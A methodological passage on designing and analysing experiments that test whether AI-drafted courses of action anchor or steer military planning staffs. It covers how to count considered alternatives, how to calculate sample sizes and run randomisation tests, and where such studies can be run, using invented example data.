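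Design studies don't always have a figure for how well evaluators agreed on the number of ideas. In the bicycle experiment, three evaluators counted the ideas as a group, which Vasconcelos and colleagues say reduced mistakes but let the evaluators influence one another and made it impossible to calculate agreement. The researchers therefore couldn't show that the count was reliable. They could show this for the ratings of how detailed each idea was, because two evaluators made those separately, with a weighted kappa of 0.856.

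### Recordings, logs and interviews

No single record captures everything a staff considers.

| Source | What it misses | Disturbance to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video recordings | Ideas nobody voices and sketches out of view | Small once officers are used to them |
| Photographs of maps and whiteboards | Reasons, and anything wiped off between photographs | Small |
| Software logs | Conversation and work on paper | Almost none |
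| Thinking aloud | Ideas that come too fast to describe | Large, since it slows people and may change how they plan |
| Interviews afterwards | Options that officers have forgotten | None during planning |

Thinking aloud suits a planner who works alone. Officers who plan together already explain many of their ideas to one another, so recordings supply much of the same evidence without interrupting their work. Interviews can clarify an ambiguous sketch, but officers may remember a passing remark as a serious option because they know that good staffs are supposed to compare several. An option that appears only in an interview should therefore not count.

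The recordings should start when the staff receives the mission. From the Green Notebook reports that operations officers often skip ahead to developing COAs while the rest of the staff is still on mission analysis. Some staffs may therefore already have an option when the AI draft arrives. The draft cannot have suggested that option, although it may still affect whether the staff develops it.

Another source is the staff's own list of rejected alternatives. In the first of the COMPOEX experiments, which tested planning software for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, each team's final briefing covered the alternatives it had considered and discarded, with reasons (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015, *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment*). Such a list takes little effort to collect and is close to what an anchoring study needs. But a staff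 that knows it will have to list discarded alternatives may invent some, so the experimenter should ask for the list only after the staff has handed in its order, then check it against the recordings.

Brender points out that a unit can keep an unchosen COA as a branch plan in case the situation changes, or use it as a deception plan, which is believable because the COA could have worked. If an alternative reappears in the order in one of these roles, the staff probably considered it seriously.

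### Number, variety and timing

Jansson and Smith's first design fixation experiment recorded the number of ideas, the features repeated from the example, the number of categories and the originality of the ideas. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the number of ideas has become the most common measure. Some researchers count only non-redundant ideas, leaving out repetitions and anything that matches the example.

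A difference in the number of ideas can be misleading if one group describes its ideas in less detail. In the bicycle experiment, the 28 students who saw no example averaged 2.39 ideas in ten minutes, compared with 1.48 for the 27 who saw one. But students who saw no example described an average of 43 percent of their ideas in words only, compared with 2 percent for those who saw one, and writing a sentence takes less time than drawing an annotated sketch.

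A detailed AI draft could lead a staff to develop fewer options in more depth. The experimenter should therefore record how fully each staff develops its options, and should not assume that a longer list is better. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite evidence that people who produce more ideas do not necessarily produce better ones.

With small changes, the measures of categories and originality also work for plans. The experimenter can count each different scheme of manoeuvre as a category, and treat an option as original if few of the other staffs considered it. A finer measure of variety is the average number of dimensions on which each pair of a staff's alternatives differs. If the three pairs among three alternatives differ on two, two and four of the five dimensions, the average is 2.7. People design throwaways to look different, which raises the average, so it should include only options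 that pass the test of work.

The order in which alternatives appear shows whether the staff had its own ideas before it began testing the draft's, or looked for others only after finding a problem. The time of the last new alternative shows when the search stopped. If unaided staffs are still producing new alternatives two hours into COA development and staffs with a draft produce none after the first half hour, the draft probably ended the search early. The experimenter still has to find out how the staffs with a draft used the remaining time, because they may have spent it on a thorough wargame.

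### The effective number of alternatives

A staff that divides its work among three alternatives searches more widely than one that gives two of them a few minutes each. The effective number of alternatives expresses this difference. It starts from the share of effort that each alternative received, p, and uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

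effective number = e^H

Suppose two staffs each spend 600 person-minutes on three alternatives before choosing one. The first spends 510, 60 and 30 minutes, or 85, 10 and 5 percent:

H = 0.138 + 0.230 + 0.150 = 0.518, so the effective number = e^0.518 = 1.7

The second spends 240, 210 and 150 minutes, or 40, 35 and 25 percent:

H = 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 = 1.081, so the effective number = e^1.081 = 2.9

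Both staffs considered three alternatives and could brief three COAs, but the first staff's effective number was less than two because it divided its time so unevenly. The effective number is 1 when all the work goes into one alternative and equals the plain count when the work is divided equally.

The minutes spent on each alternative come from the recordings and logs. The count should stop when the staff chooses its COA, because all the time spent writing the order would otherwise go to the chosen one. Time spent is also an imperfect sign of serious thought. An engineer can reject an alternative for a sound reason in two minutes, and a poor draft can take hours because the staff keeps repairing it. The effective number does not show which alternative received the most work, so the experimenter should also publish the share that went to the draft's COA.

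The invented results for the evacuation study are:

| Average per staff | Unaided (8 staffs) | With a draft (16 staffs) |
|---|---|---|
| COAs briefed | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Considered alternatives | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Effective number | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Last new option, minutes into COA development | 110 | 35 |

Among the unaided staffs, five considered three alternatives and three considered two. Among the staffs with a draft, three considered three, nine considered two and four considered one. The unaided staffs considered about 0.7 more alternatives on average, with a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting the COAs briefed would not have revealed any of this difference.

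### What COMPOEX counted

The COMPOEX experiments are among the few that tried to measure how widely planners explored possibilities. The COMPOEX software simulated the political, economic and military effects of an intervention abroad. In the first experiment, in May 2006, two teams with different sets of tools and a control group without them planned for three scenarios, including preventing a civil war. Depending on the scenario, the control group identified 10 to 44 possible unfavourable effects of a plan, while teams with the tools identified up to 313 significant effects.

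This comparison sets a range for one group against a maximum for the other, and it may count different things in each, since a significant effect need not be unfavourable. More importantly for anchoring, effects are consequences of a plan, so a team could list 313 of them having considered only one COA.

Kott and colleagues report that in the fourth experiment, in 2007, the team with the software examined over 400 actions in less than ten days, while a comparable staff without it took more than two months to examine 150. The larger number does not show that the team searched more widely for COAs, because an action could be as small as funding one more project, and planners combined hundreds of them into a single plan. Under the coding rule, 400 actions might count as one considered alternative or several, depending on whether they formed competing plans.

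The researchers also measured planners' mental models, or their understanding of how the parts of the problem fit together. Participants rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, and the program Pathfinder turned the ratings into a network. The planners' networks became more similar to an expert's over time (R² = 0.89, p = 0.05). A comparison team without the software started at about the same level, but the researchers reported no later score for it, so the improvement could have come from working on the problem longer.

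An anchoring study could use Pathfinder to test whether officers who received the same draft have more similar networks than officers who planned unaided. Comparing each officer's network with an expert's would assume that the expert understands the mission correctly, which is hard to justify when several plans are defensible. A draft that makes everyone see the port as the centre of the problem may narrow the search before anybody proposes a COA. Ten concepts make 45 pairs to rate, so officers should rate them after they hand in the order.

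### More wargame turns and more machine output

A more recent claim that AI widens the search is about a wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which two groups of 16 students used an AI agent to work out the results of each move. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students involved, reports that the two groups completed nine full turns in under three hours, while other teams completed one or two without AI. According to DVIDS, the faster turns let students explore more courses of action.

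The students had developed their COAs over the previous three days, and the nine turns covered those COAs plus one limited contingency. The turns were evidence that the students worked on existing options, which might move an option from "mentioned" to "considered", but they did not create new ones. If nine is the total for both groups, as the article's wording suggests, each group played only four or five turns, so the gain over the other teams was smaller than the fivefold increase the article claims.

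The article also equates the nine turns with 900 turns of an ordinary wargame, because the agent repeated each turn many times with different chance outcomes. Those repetitions help a staff see how much luck could affect a COA, but they don't increase the number of COAs considered. The article says that students with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches, but it doesn't publish the counts. Most branches modify an existing plan, so the coding rule would not normally count them as alternatives.

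The extra turns were still useful. In the sixth turn, the agent pointed out a fuel shortage that the students responsible for supplies had missed. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes a different experiment at the college, in which a staff doubted the AI's estimate that a friendly force would keep 75 percent of its combat power. The staff reran the turn with weaker air or artillery support and got 65, 70 and 55 percent. The officers then realised that they had been assuming weak support. They ended up with four results for one COA and a better understanding of it.

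In the same experiment, the AI's wargame results consistently favoured friendly forces when the staff described every friendly action in detail. This could narrow the search for alternatives, because a staff that sees its preferred COA win easily has less reason to look for another.

Programs that generate COAs, like those in the DASH experiments, make alternatives harder to count, because one could return a thousand COAs for the evacuation. Not all of these should count as alternatives the staff considered, since the software might discard the 990 with the highest expected losses and leave the staff to compare ten. The experimenter should report three numbers: how many options the software generated, how many the staff opened, and how many it worked on. Only the options the staff worked on count as considered alternatives. If a tool raises the first number from 3 to 1,000 but the last stays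 at 1.9, the staff has more options to choose from but is not choosing more carefully.

### When experienced planners develop one option

Many experienced planners would object that developing several COAs is a waste of time. Schmitt and Klein, in *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), base this view on observations of US Army, Navy and Marine command posts. They found that skilled planners usually recognised a preferred COA very quickly, often the first one they thought of, and then improved it. They call the requirement to create several COAs artificial and say it did not improve the plans they observed. They would rather have a staff test one friendly COA against several enemy ones. Klein (2008) adds that several researchers, working independently, had found that people did not make decisions by generating and comparing options.

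This is good evidence of how planners behave but weaker evidence that they are right to do so, because observing a staff that develops one COA cannot show whether it would have found a better one by looking further. Schmitt and Klein also never saw a wargame invalidate a COA. They think earlier analysis had already removed the flawed ones. Another explanation is that a staff with only one COA is reluctant to let it fail.

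The argument also depends on experience. *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army monograph, finds merit in single-option planning but recommends that junior leaders continue to learn the full process, because the shortcut works best for experienced people in familiar situations. A veteran's first idea deserves some trust because it draws on years of work on similar problems, but the first idea in an AI draft comes from a language model. The veteran may recognise it as sound, though judging a proposal is a different task from producing one.

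A low count is therefore not enough to show anchoring. Staffs with a draft must also have considered fewer alternatives than unaided staffs with similar experience. If the eight unaided staffs in the evacuation study had also averaged 1.9 alternatives, a narrow search would just be how these officers plan. Observers should also record how many enemy COAs each staff tests its plan against, since a staff that follows Schmitt and Klein's advice will consider few alternatives of its own but test its plan thoroughly.

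Anchoring also requires that the option a staff keeps be the draft's. If all four staffs that considered only one alternative adopted the draft's single convoy, that would fit anchoring. If they had instead rejected the draft at once and developed only a plan with waves, their search would have been just as narrow, but they would not have been anchored on the draft's COA.

Even when both requirements are met, the single convoy may be so good that a staff has no reason to look further. To test this, the experimenter can give eight new staffs a draft that moves the civilians in waves, after independent planners have judged the two COAs equally good. If these staffs choose waves without developing a single convoy, while the original staffs chose the convoy without developing waves, neither COA's merits can explain both results.

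## How many staffs are needed and how to analyse them

The evacuation study occupies 144 officers for a day and produces 24 plans, too few to settle most of its questions. Seven of the 8 staffs with version A chose the east pier, compared with 3 of the 8 with version B. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12, meaning that random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. An experimenter can get stronger evidence by recruiting more staffs or by learning more from each one, but not by counting officers instead of staffs.

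### Why the staff is the unit

If the experimenter counted the staff's choice of pier once for each officer, the result would become 42 of 48 against 18 of 48, with a p-value below 0.00001. The evidence would be no stronger, because each group of six officers still made one choice. An officer may even have opposed the plan that the staff handed in. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame about cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis, in which one player wrote of being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

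The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of all the variation in a measurement that comes from differences between groups:

ICC = variance between staffs / (variance between staffs + variance within staffs)

The design effect is the factor by which this likeness raises the number of participants a study needs. For groups of m members:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

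According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, ICCs typically lie between 0.01 and 0.10 when a whole clinical site or teaching programme receives the same training. An ICC of 0.05 with 20 learners per group nearly doubles the required sample. When six officers share a plan, the ICC is 1, the maximum, because they all have the same pier. The design effect is then 6, so 144 officers count as 144/6 = 24 observations.

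Officers in the same staff can differ on something they report individually, such as how much they trusted the draft. If the ICC for trust were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 144 answers would give as much information as about 58 independent ones. Larger staffs would add little, since doubling a staff from 6 officers to 12 would raise its equivalent from 2.4 independent answers to only 2.8.

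Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error too small and false positives too common, but *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* explains that it does not bias the estimate. Counting officers instead of staffs, for example, leaves the steering effect for the pier at 0.50 and changes only the confidence in it.

### Calculating the number of staffs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose a share p of staffs would choose the east pier after version A and a share q after version B. For 80 percent power and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the usual approximation based on the normal distribution is:

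staffs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the true shares are 75 and 25 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.25 = 11.8, or 12 staffs per version. If they are 60 and 40 percent, it gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 94.1, or 95 per version. Detecting the smaller effect would take 190 staffs, or 1,140 officers, before adding any unaided staffs.

Pooling the four arbitrary features reduces these numbers. For each plan, the experimenter calculates the share of the four features that match version A, then compares the average share between versions. If the features were unrelated, pooling would cut the variance to a quarter. The reduction will probably be smaller, because a staff that follows the draft on the pier is more likely to follow it on the reserve too. Teams tend to be consistent. In a wargame of a US–China crisis, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human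 vs. Machine*, estimated that a team of human experts had a 94 percent probability of acting aggressively in the second move if it had done so in the first, and a 65 percent probability if it had begun by de-escalating.

If r is the correlation between two features within a staff, the variance of the average is:

variance of one feature × (1 + 3r) / 4

With r = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.475. The numbers of staffs per version become:

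| True shares | One feature | Four features, r = 0.3 | Four features, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 45 | 66 |

The value of r is a guess until somebody runs a pilot, so the experimenter should plan for a range.

The small staff numbers in the table are also too low. The normal approximation treats a share as continuous, but 12 staffs can produce only 13 different shares, and the false-positive rate of Fisher's test is usually below the 5 percent allowed. For true shares of 75 and 25 percent, the exact power of Fisher's test is 41 percent with 8 staffs per version, 61 percent with 12 (not the expected 80 percent) and 83 percent with 18. For the pooled score, replacing the normal distribution with the t distribution, which allows for estimating the spread from so few staffs, raises the number needed from 6 to 7.

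Simulation can account for the remaining complications. The experimenter simulates several thousand studies of a given size, in which some staffs follow the draft more than others, some features are lopsided and an occasional staff drops out. The experimenter then applies the planned test to each study, and the share of significant results is the power. A second simulation with no steering effect checks that the test gives false alarms no more than 5 percent of the time.

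### How many teams earlier experiments obtained

Experimental wargames are the nearest precedents, because they assign teams of military or national security participants to different versions of one scenario.

| Experiment | Participants | Teams | Teams per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 | 48 | About 12 in each of four |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 | 115 | About 29 in each of four |

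The last two entries in the right-hand column assume an even split.

Seven teams can be enough to reveal a very large effect. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) told four teams that an enemy had shot down a drone and three that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. All three teams that lost a crew planned airstrikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. He writes that so small a sample precludes statistical analysis, but this result can be tested. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so if the type of aircraft made no difference, that exact split would have a probability of 1/35, or 0.029. The calculation assumes that any three teams could have received the crewed aircraft, and it overstates the evidence if nobody had named airstrikes as the outcome beforehand.

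A small number of staffs cannot reveal a moderate effect, and even 115 teams may be too few. Schneider and colleagues found that 38 and 41 percent of teams in the two conditions with a cyber weapon put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario, compared with 28 percent in each of the two conditions without one. With about 57 teams in each pair of conditions, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to 29 percentage points. The study gives much firmer evidence on nuclear use in the second scenario, where 21 and 11 percent of teams in the two conditions with the cyber weapon used nuclear arms and no team without it did.

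Obtaining 115 teams took two years and twelve rounds of play at eleven locations. Each team needed about three hours for both scenarios, and chose from a list of 16 actions instead of writing an order. The teams spent about 1,740 person-hours in total. A staff of six that plans for eight hours uses 48 person-hours, so the same total would cover 36 staffs in the evacuation study. A determined institution could test dozens of staffs, but not hundreds.

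*Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes a three-player nuclear wargame that Sandia National Laboratories put online because detecting small effects requires many games. It had an audience of thousands, yet players complained of waiting several minutes for two opponents. Assembling six officers with the right specialities for eight hours would be much harder. Replacing the staff with individual questionnaires would be easier but worse. In a comparison by Schneider and colleagues, 97.5 percent of players in a virtual wargame answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of people who received the same material as a survey.

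Lamparth and colleagues' results are a reason not to fill out a sample with staffs simulated by language models. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing the whole team as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its actions. The models they tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are old now, and newer ones may simulate disagreement better, but an experimenter would have to show that before trusting simulated staffs to vary as real ones do.

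### Getting more from the same officers

Adding features to the draft takes the fewest resources, but the benefit shrinks quickly because features within a staff are correlated. With r = 0.3 and shares of 60 and 40 percent, going from four features to eight lowers the number of staffs needed per version from 45 to 37, and no number of features could bring it below 29. Each added feature must also be a choice that planners find arbitrary, and it increases the chance that the options will clash.

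The evacuation study already matches its staffs by experience, in sets of three. Matching improves precision only if experience predicts what a staff will do. Comparing eight matched pairs leaves 7 degrees of freedom instead of 14, which raises the critical value of t from 2.14 to 2.36. The correlation between matched staffs must exceed about 0.18 to offset that increase. If one staff in a pair drops out, a paired analysis must also exclude the other.

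In a crossover, like the one at Fort Leavenworth, each staff plans one mission with a draft and another without, and half the staffs start with the draft. If the number of alternatives a staff considers on one mission correlates at 0.5 with the number it considers on the other, 6 staffs that plan twice give an average difference as precise as 24 staffs that plan once. The gain is smaller for the steering effect, because a preference for the east pier has no equivalent on the other mission.

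The main risk is carry-over. A staff that discovers on Monday that its draft overloaded the bridge will check every weight on Tuesday, even when it plans unaided. Its unaided plan would then contain fewer errors than it would have without the earlier draft, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm done by the draft. Swapping the order does not cancel this, because a staff that plans unaided first has found no flaw to carry over. If the study has to use a crossover, the experimenter should plant flaws only in the second mission, and should decide in advance to report the first mission separately, because it is the only one that no earlier draft can have affected.

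Splitting the 144 officers into smaller planning cells of three would produce 48 plans, or 16 per group, and raise the power to detect 75 against 25 percent on one feature from 41 to 74 percent. But three officers cannot cover intelligence, fires, engineering and logistics, and there are fewer people to object to a bad idea, so they might follow the draft more than a full staff would. Small cells are suitable for a pilot, or for an army whose battalions plan in threes.

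For an institution with 24 staffs, the best design combines four features, matched sets and one mission. It avoids carry-over and keeps each staff intact.

### Testing the steering effect

The scores below are invented and leave out the unaided staff in each of the eight sets. A plan's score is the number of the four features on which it has version A's option. Any start before 0400 counts as version A's option.

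| Set | Staff with version A | Staff with version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The differences add up to 14. Eight pairs with four features each could differ by at most 32, so the average steering effect is 14/32, or 0.44.

A randomisation test calculates how often the assignment alone would produce a total at least this far from zero. If the version made no difference to any staff, each would have written the same plan with the other draft, so swapping the drafts within a set would only reverse the sign of its difference. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes this flipping of assignments within pairs. Eight sets allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs. Five of these give a total of 14 or more and five give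 −14 or less, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The pier alone gave a p-value of 0.12.

The test does not assume a normal distribution, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that such tests can be reliable even with few groups. It also warns about groups that have an outsized influence on the result, but this is less of a concern here because all scores are between 0 and 4.

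*Randomised and non-randomised studies*, however, sets a minimum of four groups (here, staffs) per condition, or five to six if they are paired, because with fewer the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Six staffs can be assigned to two conditions of three in only 20 ways, so even if every staff in one condition scored higher than every staff in the other, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10.

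A low p-value from this test shows that the version changed the plan of at least one staff, but not that the average effect is above zero. For this reason, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) calls the test's hypothesis potentially less interesting. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, adjusts the test to assess the average effect, and the adjusted test performs well with as few as four treated groups. But it assumes that each group is large, and a staff with four features is not.

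The experimenter should therefore add an interval for the average effect. Treating the eight differences as a small sample from a normal distribution gives a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.77. This tells a commander more than the p-value does, because it shows that the draft very probably steers staffs, but that the study can't distinguish an effect on one staff in nine from an effect on three in four.

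A multilevel model can describe how the effect varies. Let Y be 1 if staff i's plan has version A's option for feature k, and let V be +½ if the staff's draft had that option and −½ if it had the alternative:

log odds of Y = aₖ + (b + cₖ + uᵢ) × V

Here aₖ is the general popularity of the option, b is the average pull of the draft, cₖ is the extra pull on feature k, and uᵢ is the extra tendency of staff i to follow its draft. With 16 staffs and four features, the model can estimate b only roughly and the spread of c and u hardly at all, so the randomisation test should decide whether there is an effect. The model's results also need converting from odds back into shares. For the pier alone, the odds of choosing east are nearly 12 times higher after version A, which sounds far more dramatic than the equivalent shares, 7 of 8 against 3 of 8.

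### Choosing the main measure in advance

The study produces many results, and some can look impressive by luck. With five independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. An experimenter could also report the pier, where the steering effect is 0.50, and leave out the battalion, where the invented effect is 0.25.

Preregistration prevents this. Before the first staff arrives, the experimenter deposits a dated analysis plan that specifies one primary measure (here, the average steering effect over all four features), the number of staffs, the test, the coding rules and how to treat staffs that ignore their draft. Anyone can then compare the published analysis with the plan.

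The other measures are secondary and need a correction. Holm's method ranks their p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose the plan lists four:

| Secondary measure | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of a single convoy | 0.02 | 0.0125 |
| Considered alternatives | 0.03 | 0.0167 |
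| Survival of the bridge flaw | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Survival of the fuel flaw | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The convoy result fails its test, so the procedure stops and none of the four results counts as established. The experimenter should still publish all four with intervals. Two are good candidates for the primary measure of the next study. An army worried about dangerous errors might prefer to make flaw survival the primary measure from the start.

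### What a null result can exclude

If the study had found no steering, with 4 of 8 staffs choosing the east pier after each version, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.49 either side of zero. A draft that steered four staffs in ten would still be consistent with that result. Pooling four features with r = 0.3 would narrow the interval to about 0.34 either side of zero.

Published reports on wargames often conclude too much from such results. *Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two exercises in which 29 players were told either how much AI a rival state used or that this was unknown. It found no statistically significant difference in their first response to the crisis and concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter that response. Yet 36 percent of responses were of middling severity in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Players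 in the two conditions also discussed the crisis in separate rooms. They chose their responses individually, and CSIS analysed them as individuals. If each exercise used one room per condition, there were only four rooms, and a test that compared rooms rather than players could not have given a p-value below 0.33.

Lamparth and colleagues face the same difficulty even with more teams. They treat the lack of a significant difference on about half of the 21 possible actions as a sign that language models and experts agree. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a gap of up to 18 percentage points would not be significant for an action that half the teams choose.

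To show that an effect is negligible, the experimenter must set an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The margin should be based on the consequences for the army, which for arbitrary features include predictability. If the options are otherwise equally popular, a steering effect of 0.20 lets an enemy with the same AI model guess a staff's choice correctly 60 percent of the time. If a commander can tolerate that but no more, the margin is 0.20.

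The margin for flaws depends on how often drafts contain them. If 7 percent of drafts had a serious flaw, as in the cancer doctors' review of AI replies, and the commander would accept one additional flawed plan in a hundred, flaw survival would have to stay below 0.14 (0.01/0.07). This margin is provisional because nobody has published the corresponding rate for military drafts.

The study demonstrates equivalence at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. If there is no steering, the study needs about 51 staffs per version with four pooled features, or 612 officers, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence. An army that cares only about staffs following the draft, not doing the opposite, can test the upper limit alone with about 37 staffs per version. A study with eight staffs per version can detect strong anchoring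 but is too small to establish that a drafting tool is free of it.

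## Running the study in colleges, exercises and headquarters

Only a staff college could run the evacuation study as designed. A college has many similar staffs, although its planners are students. Exercises involve real staffs and commanders, but only a handful at a time. In a working headquarters the plans are real, so an experimenter can't plant flaws in them.

| Measure | Staff college | Exercise | Working headquarters |
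|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with unaided staffs | Yes | Rarely, with so few staffs | Past plans only |
| Arbitrary features | Yes | Yes, with many in each draft | Only the order of equal options |
| Planted flaws | Yes | Yes, with the director's approval | No |
| Excess similarity | Yes | Yes, with a held-out draft | Roughly |
| Considered alternatives | Yes | Yes, if recording is possible | Partly, from saved papers |

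### Staff colleges

A college can give dozens of staffs the same mission on the same day, but the results may depend on the time of year. In the earlier exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in 2024–25, planning teams were small and students often did jobs outside their speciality. The last exercise had much larger staffs, so many students worked in their own field, according to War on the Rocks.

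An early exercise provides more staffs, but an artillery officer doing the logistics job may miss the late fuel convoy because he has never used a fuel table. The last exercise has fewer staffs but better experts. Either way, the experimenter should spread engineers and logistics officers evenly across all the groups, including the find-the-error group.

Grades can also change how students treat a draft. Some may keep it because they think the instructor wants them to use AI, and others may alter it to look independent. A student could lose marks because of a planted flaw. The simplest solution is to leave the plan ungraded and tell the students so.

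### Exercises

Large exercises contain few staffs. Avenger Triad 25 had 4,000 participants but only seven corps, according to the U.S. Army. The U.S. Army's *III Armored Corps concludes Warfighter 25-4, assuring readiness, allied strength* names four divisions among more than 7,000 personnel. With only four divisions, the p-value could not fall below 0.33, even if every division given one version scored higher than every division given the other. The corps in Avenger Triad also shared command systems, which could let one staff see another's plan.

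An experimenter can get more evidence from four divisions by randomising many features within each draft. Suppose separate coin tosses set eight arbitrary features in each division's draft, for 32 tosses in all. If the divisions ignored their drafts, their plans would still match about 16 of the 32 features. If the plans match 23, the steering effect is 2 × 23/32 − 1, or 0.44, and chance alone would produce a total at least that far from 16 about 2 percent of the time.

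The divisions don't need the same mission, because each toss creates its own comparison. However, finding eight suitable features takes a lot of checking. The result applies only to those four divisions, and others might follow a draft less.

An exercise can include a planted flaw if its director knows about it. The experimenter should collect the order and reveal the flaw before any unit acts on the order. Otherwise, the flaw could leave a convoy stuck at a bridge and waste several days of training for thousands of people.

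### What remains in a working headquarters

In a headquarters, experimenters can still randomise the order in which software displays equivalent options. Suppose a planning tool lists two supply-point sites that the headquarters' engineers have already judged equal, and a coin toss decides which comes first. Over a year, the staff uses 60 such lists and picks the first site 39 times. If the order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time.

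Listing two equally suitable sites in random order doesn't make anyone's plan worse, and the tool can tell users that the order is random. But the test measures how much planners favor the site listed first, and that effect may be weaker than the effect of a finished plan that names only one site.

The headquarters can also save every version of its drafts and orders. When an officer corrects a mistake, the saved versions show whether the mistake came from the AI draft and how many reviews it had passed. This is the closest substitute for a planted flaw, but it misses mistakes that nobody found.

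Plans that a headquarters wrote before it had AI can provide a rough baseline. The experimenter asks the current model to draft a plan for one of those missions, then measures how closely the old plan matches the draft. The model must have no access to the old plan, because it might copy it. If recent plans match their drafts much more closely than the old plans match theirs, the drafts may be influencing the recent plans. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because missions and officers change over time.

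### What West Point cadets can tell us about staffs

Results from students may not apply to experienced officers, and results from civilians may not apply to either group. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared future officers with civilians to study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets in a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the experiment, which took a median of 12 minutes. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

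Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants also read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that its testing was still under way.

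The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

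The cadets therefore followed wrong advice about half as often, but it is less clear why. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped but acknowledge they can't prove it.

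They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, but this is probably a counting error. The 516 cadet cases almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. If the AI was right in half of these, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90 percent of its correct advice. It is much more likely that in most of those 229 cases the cadets had already given the correct answer and kept it.

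The experiment can show whether individuals follow bad advice when they can check it. But participants answered before seeing the advice, so they were most like a staff that sketches its own plan before receiving a draft. They chose between two answers in a few seconds, with no colleague to object or commander to please. A staff can argue about a draft for hours and pass a mistake from one officer to another. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments for later research.

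A short individual task is still useful for choosing what to test on staffs. For example, cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. An army could test several descriptions of its drafting tool on individuals, then try the two with the most different results on whole staffs.

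### Conditions that could change the result

An experiment with 24 staffs can vary only one or two conditions besides the draft. The experimenter should choose conditions that an army can control, and keep the others constant or record them.

Time pressure is worth varying because a commander can often give a staff more time. The West Point experiment can't show how time pressure affects reliance, because the analysis of wrong advice left out the harder rounds, and those rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

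The commander's stated preference is also worth varying, because a staff may keep the draft's single convoy out of obedience rather than anchoring if the commander praises it. A college can play one group a recording in which the commander prefers a single convoy, and another group one in which the commander expresses no preference. In an exercise, the commander will speak freely, so observers should record what he or she says about the draft and when. They should also note the rank of the first officer to defend or criticise the draft, since junior officers may not want to contradict a colonel.

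Officers who have never used a tool may rely on it too much or give up on it. War on the Rocks reports that many students at the Marine Corps college were eager to use the language model but became frustrated when they couldn't get useful answers. Every staff should have the same training before the study, and the experimenter should record each officer's previous experience.

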